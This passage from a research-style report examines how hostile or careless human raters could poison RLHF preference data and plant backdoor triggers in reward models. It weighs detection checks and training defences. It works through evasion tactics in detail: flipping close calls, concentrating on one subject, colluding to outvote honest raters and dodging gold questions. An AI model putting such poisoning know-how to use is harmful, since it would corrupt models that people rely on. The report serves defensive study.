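In a trial by Prolific, a detection tool recognised all 125 surveys that AI had completed and didn't wrongly flag any of 124 human ones. Prolific sells access to survey participants, so it has an interest in this result. The AI surveys came from only five systems, and a cheat who knew about the tool might evade it more often. Westwood turned down an invitation to take part and objects that outsiders can't test the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger, though one of them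 works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Prolific's researchers also gave the survey to three chatbots as a benchmark, which did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. A check for bad work will therefore tend to pass chatbot answers, so detecting AI use requires a different kind of check.

Researchers can hide an instruction that only a machine will read. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, the researchers asked for general feedback and added white text on a white background telling the reader to name hazelnut as a favourite ice cream. They excluded anyone who mentioned hazelnut. They also blocked pasting into text boxes, recorded attempts to paste, and used software that estimates whether a visitor is a bot.

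Ordinary quality checks catch automatic form-fillers and people who copy whole pages into a chatbot, but not someone who reads the question and types it into a chatbot on their phone. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, asking for a written explanation used to be the best defence because older bots couldn't write a sensible one, but chatbots can.

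Agreement checks may be more likely to flag an honest crowdworker than one who passes everything to a chatbot. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from language models, human coders and 165 crowdworkers on tasks from published research. The models' labels agreed with the human coders' labels about as well as the coders' labels agreed with one another, while the crowdworkers' labels consistently agreed less.

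*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found much the same when 468 Prolific workers judged how AI assistants had behaved. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 against the workers' average judgement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Individual workers, who had to pass attention checks, averaged 0.32 against the rest of their group.

When raters use the same chatbot, they also break the Dawid-Skene model's assumption that raters make independent errors. If three raters who are each right 80% of the time all call an answer harmful, and harmful and safe answers are equally common, the model puts the odds that the answer is harmful at 64 to 1. If all three copied the same chatbot, their labels amount to one opinion, and the odds are only 4 to 1. Because the copies always agree, the model will tend to overestimate their accuracy and give too little weight to an honest rater who disagrees.

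Vendors do catch some raters who use chatbots, and some of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for it. They are easiest to catch when they have to write something, because a reviewer can recognise a chatbot's wording. A rater who only chooses between two answers leaves only a choice and its timing for a reviewer to check.

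## Can any check tell a malicious rater from a careless one?

A developer who suspects a rater can look at the labels, the time spent on each one and what other people chose on the same pairs, but this data doesn't show why the rater made a choice. The developer can therefore tell malice from carelessness only if the two produce different patterns of error and there are enough labels to detect the difference.

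Bayes' rule puts this more exactly. If $L$ is the pattern of a rater's labels, then

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid L)}{P(\text{careless}\mid L)}=\frac{P(L\mid \text{malicious})}{P(L\mid \text{careless})}\times\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{careless})}.$$

The last fraction is the odds before anyone looks at the labels. If careless raters produce a pattern as often as malicious ones, the fraction before it equals 1 and the labels leave the odds unchanged. Even when a pattern is much more common among malicious raters, carelessness may still be the likelier explanation. Suppose there are 200 careless raters for every malicious one, and a pattern is 50 times as likely to come from a malicious rater. The odds are still 4 to 1 that the rater was careless. Nobody knows the real ratio, since there is no publicly confirmed case of a paid rater poisoning a major model.

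Malicious raters can choose which errors to make. One who deliberately made random errors would look exactly like a careless rater, but would do about as little damage. An effective attack needs errors that push the model in the same direction, and a developer can look for that pattern.

### Random errors and complete reversals

Simple patterns are easy to find when several raters label the same items. *BayesJudge* (2026) simulates two ordinary human raters, two AI judges and one rater who always chooses answer A. The method estimates a table of error rates for each rater, much as the Dawid-Skene model does. It identified the always-A habit almost perfectly, and its estimates for a normal rater got no worse. The paper calls the always-A rater "adversarial", but a bored person who always clicked A would produce the same labels.

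Tests on real preference data also give more evidence about noise than about malice. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate each rater's reliability while the policy is training and give less weight to labels that are probably wrong. When they added random errors to copies of a public dataset, the estimates closely matched the true error rates. On MultiPref, the dataset with 227 raters, the method estimated that most raters were reliable and largely discounted the labels of a smaller group. Llama 3 8B trained this way beat a reference model in 41% of comparisons on a benchmark that corrects for answer length, compared with 37% when trained with ordinary DPO.

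*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimated full error tables for the same raters. The average reliability was 0.65, where 1 means a rater always matches the estimated true preference. Most of the people who scored below 0.4 had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate, so a developer who dismissed the lowest scorers would mainly have dismissed people who had done little work. Neither study included a confirmed malicious rater.

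A rater who reverses every label is easy to spot as well, and the labels are even useful. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$, which can be negative, and learn it together with the reward model:

$$P_k(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big).$$

The method adds one number per rater to the Bradley-Terry formula. A reliable rater gets a positive value, and a random one gets a value near zero, which removes most of that rater's influence. A consistently reversed rater gets a negative value, which flips their labels back. Unlike the Dawid-Skene model, the method doesn't need two people to label the same pair, because everyone's labels train one shared reward model.

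Like the Dawid-Skene model, though, the method needs an honest majority, because reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. In simulations with ten raters, it chose correctly about 99% of the time if reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, it chose wrongly in all 200 runs. Hosseini and colleagues tested simulated raters on simulated robots, so nobody knows how well the method would work for chatbots.

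The method can also treat partial sabotage as noise. When the hostile rater reversed labels only a quarter or half of the time, the trust value ended up near zero or slightly positive, so the method discounted the rater's labels without inverting them, as it would a careless rater's.

Reversing every label does not prove malice either. The Anthropic workers who switched tasks, for example, could have done so out of habit. The developer can correct the labels in both cases, but should send a confused worker new instructions and close a malicious worker's account.

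### How many labels it takes to notice a few flips

A cautious attacker would flip only a small share of labels. Suppose any two honest raters agree on 63% of pairs, the rate Bai and colleagues measured between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Each flip turns an agreement into a disagreement, or the reverse, so if honest agreement is $a$ and a rater flips a share $f$ of labels at random, that rater's agreement with others falls by $f(2a-1)$. If $f$ is 5%, agreement falls by 1.3 points, from 63% to 61.7%.

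Measured agreement also varies by chance, with a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$ over $n$ pairs. For the fall to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, the developer needs

$$n=\frac{4a(1-a)}{f^2(2a-1)^2}=\frac{4\times 0.63\times 0.37}{0.013^2}\approx 5{,}500$$

pairs that both this rater and somebody else have labelled. One of Anthropic's most prolific early workers would have supplied about 6,500 comparisons in all, so the company would have had to pay for a second opinion on most of them. Even then the check would catch the rater only about half the time, because a fall that averages two standard errors will often measure less. Catching the rater 80% of the time takes about 11,000 pairs.

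The calculation also assumes that every honest rater agrees with others at exactly the same rate, which makes detection look easier than it is. Honest raters surely differ by a few points, so a 1.3-point drop in agreement would not stand out, however precisely the developer measured it.

The answer depends heavily on which pairs the rater flips. Flipping a clear-cut pair nearly always creates a disagreement, but flipping a close call often goes unnoticed. In the table, overall agreement stays at 63% while the rater's behavior varies.

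| Rater's behaviour | Honest agreement on the affected pairs | Fall in overall agreement | Double-labelled pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 5% of labels, all on close calls | 55% | 0.5 points | 37,000 |
| Flips 5% at random | 63% | 1.3 points | 5,500 |
| Makes 10% random errors | 63% | 2.6 points | 1,400 |
| Flips 5%, all on clear-cut pairs | 95% | 4.5 points | 460 |

Gold questions expose the last rater even faster, because they are clear-cut too. If clear-cut pairs make up a tenth of the work, this rater is reversing half of them and would fail a ten-question test with a pass mark of eight about 95% of the time. An attacker would be much safer reversing close calls.

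A careless rater who mistakenly flips 10% of labels at random looks worse than a malicious rater who deliberately flips 5%, and will probably lose the job first. If honest raters get 95% of gold questions (those with known answers) right, the careless rater gets about 86%. The malicious rater can still get 95% by flipping labels only on subjects that the gold questions don't cover.

The malicious rater can do more damage than the careless one while making fewer errors. In the invented dataset from earlier, 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern medicines, and raters prefer the more cautious answer in 73% of those. If the two raters each label 4,000 comparisons, the careless one makes 400 errors, of which about four concern medicines, and the 73% falls to 72.8%. The malicious one makes only 200 errors, but if the vendor has assigned this person to a medical project, all 200 could reverse cautious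 choices about medicines, lowering the 73% to 53%.

However, one person can hide only up to a point. Poisoning 0.5% of a dataset was enough to corrupt Rando and Tramèr's reward model. To reach that rate, a rater who supplies 4% of the dataset must give false labels on one in eight of their own pairs. If those pairs are typical, agreement falls by 3.3 points and the developer needs about 880 double-labelled pairs to detect this. If the false labels favour a plainly harmful answer over a refusal, agreement falls by 11 points and about 75 pairs are enough. A developer who had a few hundred of each busy rater's pairs labelled again would have a good chance of noticing such a lone attacker.

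### Errors on one kind of item

An average over all of a rater's work hides errors concentrated in one subject. If a rater reverses every label about medicines and labels everything else honestly, their agreement with other people on medicines drops from 63% to 37%. A developer who already suspects that subject needs only about 14 double-labelled pairs to detect this drop.

A developer with no such suspicion has to test every combination of rater and subject. With 40 raters and 200 subjects, that means 8,000 tests, and a threshold of two standard errors would flag about 180 of them by chance alone. Reducing that to one expected false alarm takes roughly 46 double-labelled pairs per rater on each subject, or 9,200 per rater. Testing by subject also won't help if the rater's false labels depend on a secret word in the prompt.

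A reliability score can even protect this rater. In Cao and colleagues' method, the confidence that a label is correct is

$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the current model gives to the rater's choice and $\eta$ is the rater's reliability. Suppose the model gives a false label a probability of 27%. Coming from a mediocre rater with a reliability of 0.6, the label gets a confidence of 36%, and training pushes towards the other answer. Coming from a rater with a reliability of 0.9, it gets 77%, and training pushes towards the false one. A malicious rater who does honest work on other subjects earns that higher score.

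A developer can find labels that share a bias if they know which bias to look for. An influence function estimates how much each training example raises or lowers a model's loss on a separate set of test examples. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) flipped labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data to favour either long or sycophantic answers, then trained reward models on the result. Influence functions found the flipped labels better than every alternative tested, including asking a language model. But the paper used test examples designed to expose these two biases, and a developer who had never thought of sycophancy would not have had the right examples.

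The direction of a rater's errors distinguishes carelessness from purpose better than their number does. Suppose a rater disagrees with the majority on 50 pairs in which one answer mentions a certain brand. If the rater chose the answer with the brand in 40 of them, carelessness is a poor explanation, because a fair coin flipped 50 times would land heads 40 or more times less than once in 80,000 tries. The rater may have taken a bribe or may just like the brand.

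*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the working conditions of paid labellers may also shift their judgements systematically, and proposes ways to audit for it. The paper presents this as a plausible and testable idea, not as an established effect. If it is right, tired raters on the same late shift could develop the same bias and appear to be coordinating deliberately.

### Raters who act together

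A group can spread an attack so that no member stands out. One person who supplies 1% of a dataset and wants to poison 0.5% of it has to falsify half of their labels, which about 55 double-labelled pairs would reveal. Ten people who each supply 1% need to falsify only 5% of theirs. Detecting that takes 5,500 double-labelled pairs per person if the falsified labels fall on typical pairs, but in a dataset the size of the harmlessness set that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, each person would have supplied only about 425 pairs.

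Colluding workers can also learn to recognise gold questions by comparing notes.

Researchers in adversarial crowdsourcing study what a manager can still work out when some raters coordinate. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) scores raters by how often they are in a small minority. When raters disagree on an item, those who chose the same label split one penalty point equally. If four people say "safe" and one says "harmful", each of the four gets a quarter of a point and the fifth gets a whole point. A rater's penalty is the average over all disputed items.

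Jagabathula and colleagues proved that, given a large enough honest majority and enough labels, this score identifies adversaries who always give the same answer. It also flags honest people who make many mistakes. The researchers argue that some confusion is unavoidable because unreliable honest workers are hard to distinguish from adversaries. The score therefore helps find bad labels but provides little evidence of intent.

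A coordinated group can make honest raters score worse than the colluders. Suppose three honest raters label each item correctly and five colluders label every item wrongly. The honest raters split each penalty point three ways and the colluders split theirs five ways, so the honest raters look worse and the manager removes them. A majority vote gets every label wrong, and so does the EM algorithm when it starts from the majority vote. The colluders only have to outnumber the honest raters on each item, not in the whole workforce, so five could do this in a workforce of a hundred.

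Jagabathula and colleagues' remedy is to give each side's whole penalty point to one person, spreading the points as evenly as possible, and to add the points up without averaging. Suppose there are 1,000 items, and the honest labels come from 100 people who do 30 items each. If 1,000 points are spread evenly among those people, they get 10 each, while the five colluders get 200 each. The drawback is that busy honest workers also collect more points than occasional ones.

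No scoring rule that relies on labels alone works in every case. If two raters always disagree, their votes can't show which one is honest. Jagabathula and colleagues extended this argument to groups, showing that $k$ attackers can sometimes make themselves indistinguishable from $k$ honest raters. But they proved only a small amount of damage to be unavoidable, one or two items when there are ten attackers and three honest raters per item.

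Their experiments on five real datasets, which covered tasks such as judging the sentiment of tweets, suggest that removing workers helps with ordinary bad work. Removing between one and ten workers, whichever number gave the best result in each case, raised accuracy by an average of 9.8% across six ways of combining labels. Much of that average comes from one method that had done badly on uneven workloads, and the gain for a simple majority vote was 3.7%. Nobody established that any of the removed workers meant harm. Many had given nearly everything the same label or had answered without regard to the truth. A few were accurate on only one kind of answer, perhaps because the task was subjective.

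Random assignment makes collusion harder. If 5% of raters collude and each pair goes to three people at random, colluders form a majority on only 0.7% of pairs. That is still more than 0.5%, but most of those pairs would probably be useless to the attackers.

Without trusted labels, checks seem to need an honest majority of raters. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (2018) presents an efficient method that, given enough data, can correctly estimate workers' error rates even when almost half of them collude perfectly and make different errors on different tasks. But a rater's overall error rate doesn't show which tasks they get wrong.

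A few trusted labels can overcome this limit. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who wants to pick out the best items in a large collection when most of the raters may be hostile and colluding. Honest raters roughly agree, so they form one large cluster. If they make up at least 30% of the workforce, there can be at most three separate clusters of that size. The manager rates a few items personally and trusts the cluster that best matches those ratings. The manager does this after everyone else has finished, so no one can know in advance which items will be checked. Colluders can copy the structure of the honest cluster with the items shuffled, but they will match the manager's ratings only by luck.

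The manager's workload doesn't grow with the size of the collection. Let $\alpha$ be the honest share of raters, $\beta$ the share of items to select, and $\epsilon$ the loss in average quality that the manager will accept. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the method needs

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon^2}\ \text{ratings from the manager}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\ \text{from each rater.}$$

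If 40% of raters are honest, half of the items are to be selected and the tolerance is 10%, that gives about 200 ratings from the manager and more than 300,000 from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say the raters' figure is probably higher than necessary, so the result is better read as a proof of what is possible than as a plan.

The tolerance $\epsilon$ matters more for backdoors because half a percent of bad pairs can corrupt a reward model, whereas a selection 10% worse than the ideal may be fine for ordinary training data. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.5% raises the manager's share to about 80,000 ratings, nearly twice the number of comparisons in the harmlessness set. Trusted labels are therefore a good defence against a hostile crowd trying to ruin a dataset, but a much weaker one against a few people trying to corrupt a small part of it.

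### When the disagreement is honest

Some people produce unusual labels because they see the question differently. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that traditional quality checks don't apply to preference data, because people differ and no pair has a true label. This is a fair description of many pairs, but not all. Under most guidelines, for example, refusing to explain how to make a toxic gas is plainly the correct response.

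In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how consistently people rate similar items in two public datasets. They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. By that standard, 20% of the pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other were inconsistent. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm score of 100 and a reworded version 0.

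When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters had scored harm 13 points higher on average, so the filtering made the dataset's standard stricter as well as more consistent. It is still unknown whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

The inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so laziness alone does not explain it. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of it, so a developer has no simple way to screen for it when hiring. A careful attacker can also pass a consistency check by always favouring harmful answers. An honest rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass too, even when the developer meant something else.

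Whether an unusual label is a mistake depends on what the developer wants from raters. Coyne describes three possible roles. Raters may apply the developer's own preferences, or they may provide evidence about facts or public opinion. A representative group of raters may also have some authority to decide how the model should behave, as a jury or a small legislature would. A rater who disagrees with everyone has made an error if the job is to apply the developer's preferences, but may be informative if the job is to provide evidence, and is entitled to a vote if raters have authority.

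When raters have a vote, an unpopular opinion is legitimate, but voting from five accounts or hiding a trigger in the prompts is an attack. The developer should then check who is voting, how often, and whether anyone has tampered with the prompts. Coyne recommends dividing the labelling into separate questions and choosing the raters' role for each. For example, a developer could test raters strictly on whether an answer contains weapon instructions but let them disagree about its tone.

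Treating disagreement as a sign of attack would mostly punish innocent people. If one rater in 1,000 is malicious and the developer flags everyone whose agreement with other raters is more than two standard errors below average, it will flag about 23 honest raters per 1,000 by chance. At least 95% of the people flagged would then be innocent, even if the check never missed a malicious rater. Some would lose their income. Other raters might learn to guess what most people will choose, which would raise agreement but make the labels less informative.

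A filter can remove sincere disagreement without flagging any rater. Huang and colleagues' method discards a pair when it estimates that the two answers are equally good. On MultiPref, this raised the share of discarded pairs from 12% to 29%. The resulting models were usually better, so many of those pairs were probably noise, but the discarded pairs would also include questions on which people sincerely differ. An attacker might also exploit the rule by adding a false label that can't reverse the verdict on a pair but creates enough disagreement to remove the pair from training.

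### Which checks detect which raters

In the table, "shown" means an experiment, often with simulated raters, or a mathematical proof supports the entry. "Argued" means the entry rests on reasoning, and "unknown" means there is little evidence either way. No entry comes from a test on a confirmed malicious rater in real preference data, because nobody appears to have published such a test.

| Check | Random errors | Always reversed | Wrong on one kind of item | Group acting together | Honest dissent |
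|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | Detect frequent errors (argued) | Detect (argued) | Miss, unless a question covers that kind (argued) | Miss, if members share the answers (argued) | Rarely flag it if the questions are clear-cut (argued) |
| Time on task | Detects haste only (argued) | Misses (argued) | Misses (argued) | Unknown | Rarely flags it (argued) |
| Agreement and reliability scores | Detect (shown) | Detect, given an honest majority (shown) | Usually miss (argued) | Fail where the group outvotes honest raters (shown) | Can flag it as error (argued) |
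| Repeated or reworded questions | Detect (argued) | Miss (argued) | Miss (argued) | Unknown | Removing inconsistent raters changes the verdicts (shown) |
| Influence functions | Unknown | Unknown | Detect a bias the developer already suspects (shown) | Unknown | Can't separate it from malice (argued) |
| Trusted labels added afterwards | Limit the damage (shown) | Limit the damage (shown) | Miss a small share of bad labels (argued) | Limit the damage, even from a hostile majority (shown) | Favour raters who agree with the manager (argued) |

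## What protects training when a bad rater cannot be identified?

A developer who can't identify a hostile rater can still limit how much any one rater's false labels affect the model. The safeguards range from how the vendor assigns work to how the developer tests the finished model. Most of them depend on assumptions about how many labels are false or how the attacker chose them.

### Dividing the work between raters

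The cheapest protection against a backdoor is probably to have one person write each prompt and another judge the answers, as Rando and Tramèr suggested. Suppose 5% of raters are accomplices and each prompt goes to another rater at random. The accomplices write 5% of the prompts, but only 5% of those reach another accomplice, so about 0.25% of the dataset combines the trigger with a false label. Honest people judge the other 95% of the trigger prompts, and their labels train the model to ignore the trigger.

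The drawback is that someone who didn't write the question may judge the answer less well, especially in a long conversation. Nobody appears to have measured that loss or tested the arrangement against an attack. It also doesn't protect against a rater who reverses labels on ordinary prompts.

Asking several people to judge each pair helps with both problems. If a share $p$ of a large workforce is hostile and the developer assigns three raters at random, the chance that at least two of them are hostile is

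$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3.$$

For $p=5\%$ this gives the 0.7% from the previous section. If the hostile raters act independently, the danger is smaller still, because two of them must also want the same wrong answer. Collecting three labels per pair costs three times as much, but it also improves the honest data. If each rater picks the better answer 73% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority picks it 82% of the time.

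The 0.7% figure assumes the developer draws each rater separately from the whole workforce. If six accomplices join the same 30-person project and the developer draws three raters from that project, they hold a majority on about 9% of its pairs. If raters can choose their own tasks, two accomplices can pick the same pairs and win every vote on them, and so can one person with two accounts. Accomplices don't need to discuss individual pairs, because they can tell from a trigger in the prompt which way to vote. The developer therefore has to check that accounts belong to different people, assign tasks at random across projects, and hide each rater's vote from the others.

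Capping each person's share of the labels limits the damage a lone attacker can do. With a 0.5% cap, poisoning 5% of a dataset takes at least ten people, though one person could still supply the 0.5% that was enough to corrupt Rando and Tramèr's reward model. The cap would require at least 200 raters, while about 20 people produced 80% of Anthropic's early data. The developer would have to recruit and train more raters and give less work to the most experienced ones. The cap should also apply within each subject, since someone who supplied 0.5% of all the labels might have supplied most of the labels about one medicine.

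Keeping records of who wrote each prompt, who labelled it, when, and under which version of the guidelines has almost no effect on clean data. These records don't prevent an attack, but a developer who later discovers one needs them to remove the attacker's labels and retrain. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a nonprofit that works on software security, recommends such records for the whole supply chain, including which vendor labelled which data. It warns that the records are less useful if they are false or incomplete. A stolen account, for example, would put the wrong person's name on the labels.

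The developer can also keep the raters' prompts out of later training. If trusted staff write new prompts for PPO, those prompts won't contain a rare secret word, so the corrupted reward model will have no triggered answers to reward. Clean data for supervised fine-tuning may also help. It stopped the attack in Sanderson and colleagues' tests, but not in Rando and Tramèr's.

Separating the stages might require staff to write thousands of extra prompts, since Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 for PPO. Separation offers less protection against a trigger such as anger, which appears in new prompts anyway, and DPO has no separate stage to protect.

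### Searching the data for triggers and harmful labels

A rare trigger word should leave a statistical trace in the dataset. Suppose the developer trains a reward model without one rater's labels, and its predictions match honest labels 74% of the time, about the accuracy of Rando and Tramèr's reward models. On prompts where the excluded rater used the trigger word and reversed the correct label, the predictions would match the rater's labels about 26% of the time. In 30 such prompts, they would match about 8 labels, compared with about 22 if the rater had labeled honestly.

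The chance of getting 8 or fewer agreements from honest labels is about one in 12 million, so a developer could check 50,000 words and expect almost no false alarms from chance alone. Some words would still be flagged for innocent reasons, such as when people and the reward model disagree about a subject, so a person would have to read the flagged prompts. This calculation shows that finding a fixed rare word is feasible, but it isn't a tested defence. The check would also miss an attacker who used a common phrase or a general tone.

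OWASP lists methods that examine the model's internal activity instead of the words in the training data. Activation clustering, for example, groups training examples by the activity they produce, because examples with a trigger may form their own group. OWASP cautions that attackers can make poisoned examples resemble normal ones and that filters may remove rare but valid data. It also suggests distorting untrusted training data to break triggers. For text, a developer could have a language model reword every prompt before training. That should remove most secret trigger words, but it could change what some prompts mean, and a trigger such as anger might well remain.

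Influence functions start from the model's behaviour and work back to the labels. If the test examples are pairs with trusted labels, the score of a training pair $d$ is

$$I(d)=-\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(d).$$

Here $\nabla\ell(d)$ is the gradient of the loss on pair $d$, $H$ is the curvature of the whole training loss, and $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the trusted pairs. A positive score means giving pair $d$ more weight would make the model worse on the trusted pairs.

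*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* ran its tests on planted biases with a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. A label the researchers had flipped to favour long answers scored higher than an unflipped label about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For labels flipped to favour flattery, the figure was 71%.

They also applied the method to Anthropic's original data, with no planted errors. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels with the worst scores on the length-bias test to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. But 38 of the flagged labels were right and the other 15 were ties, so deleting everything the method flags would also remove many good labels.

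The trusted set can be small, since 50 pairs were enough in these tests, but it has to resemble the training data. When the researchers took the trusted pairs from another dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. The amount of computation is manageable. Preparing 100,000 training pairs took about 11 hours, and scoring them then took about a minute and a half.

Influence functions may be most useful after something has gone wrong. If users report that a strange word makes the chatbot answer harmful requests, the developer can add that word to some harmful prompts, label them correctly, and use them as the trusted set. Adding up each rater's scores would then show whose labels contributed most to the behavior. The researchers tested rater biases, not backdoors, so it is unclear how well this would work.

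### Changing the loss to allow for false labels

Some defences leave the dataset alone and change how the model learns from it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same known probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed, independently of the others. They replace the usual loss $\ell$ on each pair with

$$\hat\ell=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{label as recorded})-\varepsilon\,\ell(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

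If the better answer in a pair scores 1 point higher, ordinary DPO gives a loss of 0.31 when the label is correct and 1.31 when it is reversed. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the new losses are 0.19 and 1.44. Nine correct labels and one reversed label then average 0.31, the same as ten correct labels under ordinary DPO, so random errors cancel out on average.

The errors from false labels don't cancel on any single pair. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that when a label is false, their method pushes the policy harder in the wrong direction. In the example, the pull from a false label rises from 0.73 to 0.86, and the pull from a correct one rises from 0.27 to 0.39. The method works because correct labels are more common.

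The correction requires roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. That is about 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as much at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, while the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. A similar correction to the reward model raised PPO's score from 0.78 to 0.94.

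An attacker who chooses which labels to flip breaks the assumption. In the earlier medicine example, 100 chosen flips lowered the share of cautious choices from 73% to 63%, but the flip rate across the whole dataset was only 0.1%. A correction that uses this rate changes the 63% to

$$\frac{0.63-0.001}{1-0.002}=63.03\%,$$

which repairs almost nothing. A larger $\varepsilon$ would repair more of the damage here but would distort all the honest data.

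Correcting for random label flips can even help an attacker if most labels on a subject already favour the attacker's side. If only 40% of the medicine labels favour caution, a correction for 10% random flips lowers the figure to 37.5%. On prompts with a trigger, where every label may be false, the correction treats the attacker's unanimous labels as even stronger evidence.

Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, address labelling errors that depend on the content of the answers. They first give the model examples of each known bias, with a special trigger in the prompt, so that the trigger makes the model imitate the bias. They then train on the main dataset with a loss that steers the model away from that behaviour. In a test on Llama 2 7B with 15% of the labels corrupted towards harmful answers, their method had a harmfulness score of 2.94. Ordinary DPO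 scored 3.67, and the correction that assumes random flips did slightly worse, at 3.96.

This method works only on biases the developer already knows about and can supply examples of. It also involves deliberately planting a trigger for harmful behaviour, so the developer would want to make sure the trigger no longer works in the released model.

### Dropping the pairs that could do most harm

Yang and colleagues, who had earlier calculated how many flips an attack needs, later designed a defence that scores each preference pair by how much harm flipping its label could do, without trying to guess which labels are false. A pair's impact score is the size of the fixed gradient shift that flipping its label causes in a log-linear policy. The score is the same whichever answer the rater preferred, so an attacker can't lower it by flipping the label.

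Trim-K drops the $K$ pairs with the highest scores before training. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight, with the least weight on the highest scores. For Trim-K with $N$ pairs and at most $K$ flips, the gradient differs from that of DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

$$B_{\text{clean}}+\frac{K\,\delta(K)}{N-K}.$$

The first term is the error the defence causes by discarding honest information. The second is the most error the surviving flips can cause, where $\delta(K)$ is the highest score among the remaining pairs.

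Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 pairs are false, that the 1,000 highest scores average 0.2, and that the next highest is 0.1. Without a defence, the false pairs can shift the average gradient by at most 0.002. Trimming the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs lowers this limit to about 0.001, but discarding them could itself shift the gradient by up to 0.003, by Yang and colleagues' general limit for the first term. Trimming is therefore worthwhile only if the discarded pairs are mostly redundant with the rest.

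The test of the defence used 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped in three ways. The table shows the KL divergence between each trained policy and the policy that ordinary DPO learns from clean data, where 0 means no difference. "Regularised" versions add a penalty for moving away from the reference model's weights. WDPO is an existing method for data whose raters differ from the people the model will serve.

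| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the highest impact | Flips towards a chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO, regularised | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
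| Correction for random flips (Chowdhury and colleagues) | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The correction for random flips was the best method against random flips but by far the worst against targeted flips, which are the most realistic of the three attacks for someone with a goal. Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes, but when used by itself against targeted flips, it did worse than no defence. It dropped only 42% of the flipped pairs and also discarded nearly 28,000 honest ones.

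Regularisation accounts for most of the improvement against the targeted attack, and trimming adds a little. WDPO did better still, but its result was nearly the same in every column, including the one for clean data. WDPO probably limits what the policy learns from any labels, true or false.

A developer also has to guess $K$. The guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than $K$ labels, and too high a guess wastes good data. When Yang and colleagues set $K$ to 30% on data with no false labels, Trim-K's policy ended up 0.018 from the clean policy and Soft-Trim-K's ended up 0.007 from it. In a separate test with 20% of labels flipped, they chose $K$ by comparing the results with the clean policy, which a real developer wouldn't have. Even then, only 15 of the 36 values they chose were 20% or higher.

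At more plausible attack sizes, the defence can leave the trained policy further from the clean policy than ordinary training would. With 5% of the labels flipped in a smaller sample of the same dataset, ordinary DPO ended up 0.015 from the clean policy, Trim-K 0.018 and regularised Trim-K 0.030. This distance doesn't directly measure quality or safety, so a defended model could be further away and still refuse harmful requests more often. The experiments couldn't test this because they trained simple policies on fixed features from a small text model. A preliminary test with a small neural network gave similar results, but the guarantee doesn't cover neural networks.

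### Voting among separately trained models

A certified defence comes with a proof that a given number of changes to the training data can't alter a particular output, whatever changes the attacker chooses. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) do this by dividing the data into separate parts, training a model on each and letting the models vote. A poisoned example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote and reduce the winner's lead by at most two. If 16 of 20 models vote to refuse a request and 4 vote to comply, five poisoned examples can't reverse the decision.

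More parts allow a stronger guarantee but leave less data for each model. The guarantee can never exceed half the number of parts. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, Levine and Feizi compared two settings for attacks that flip labels:

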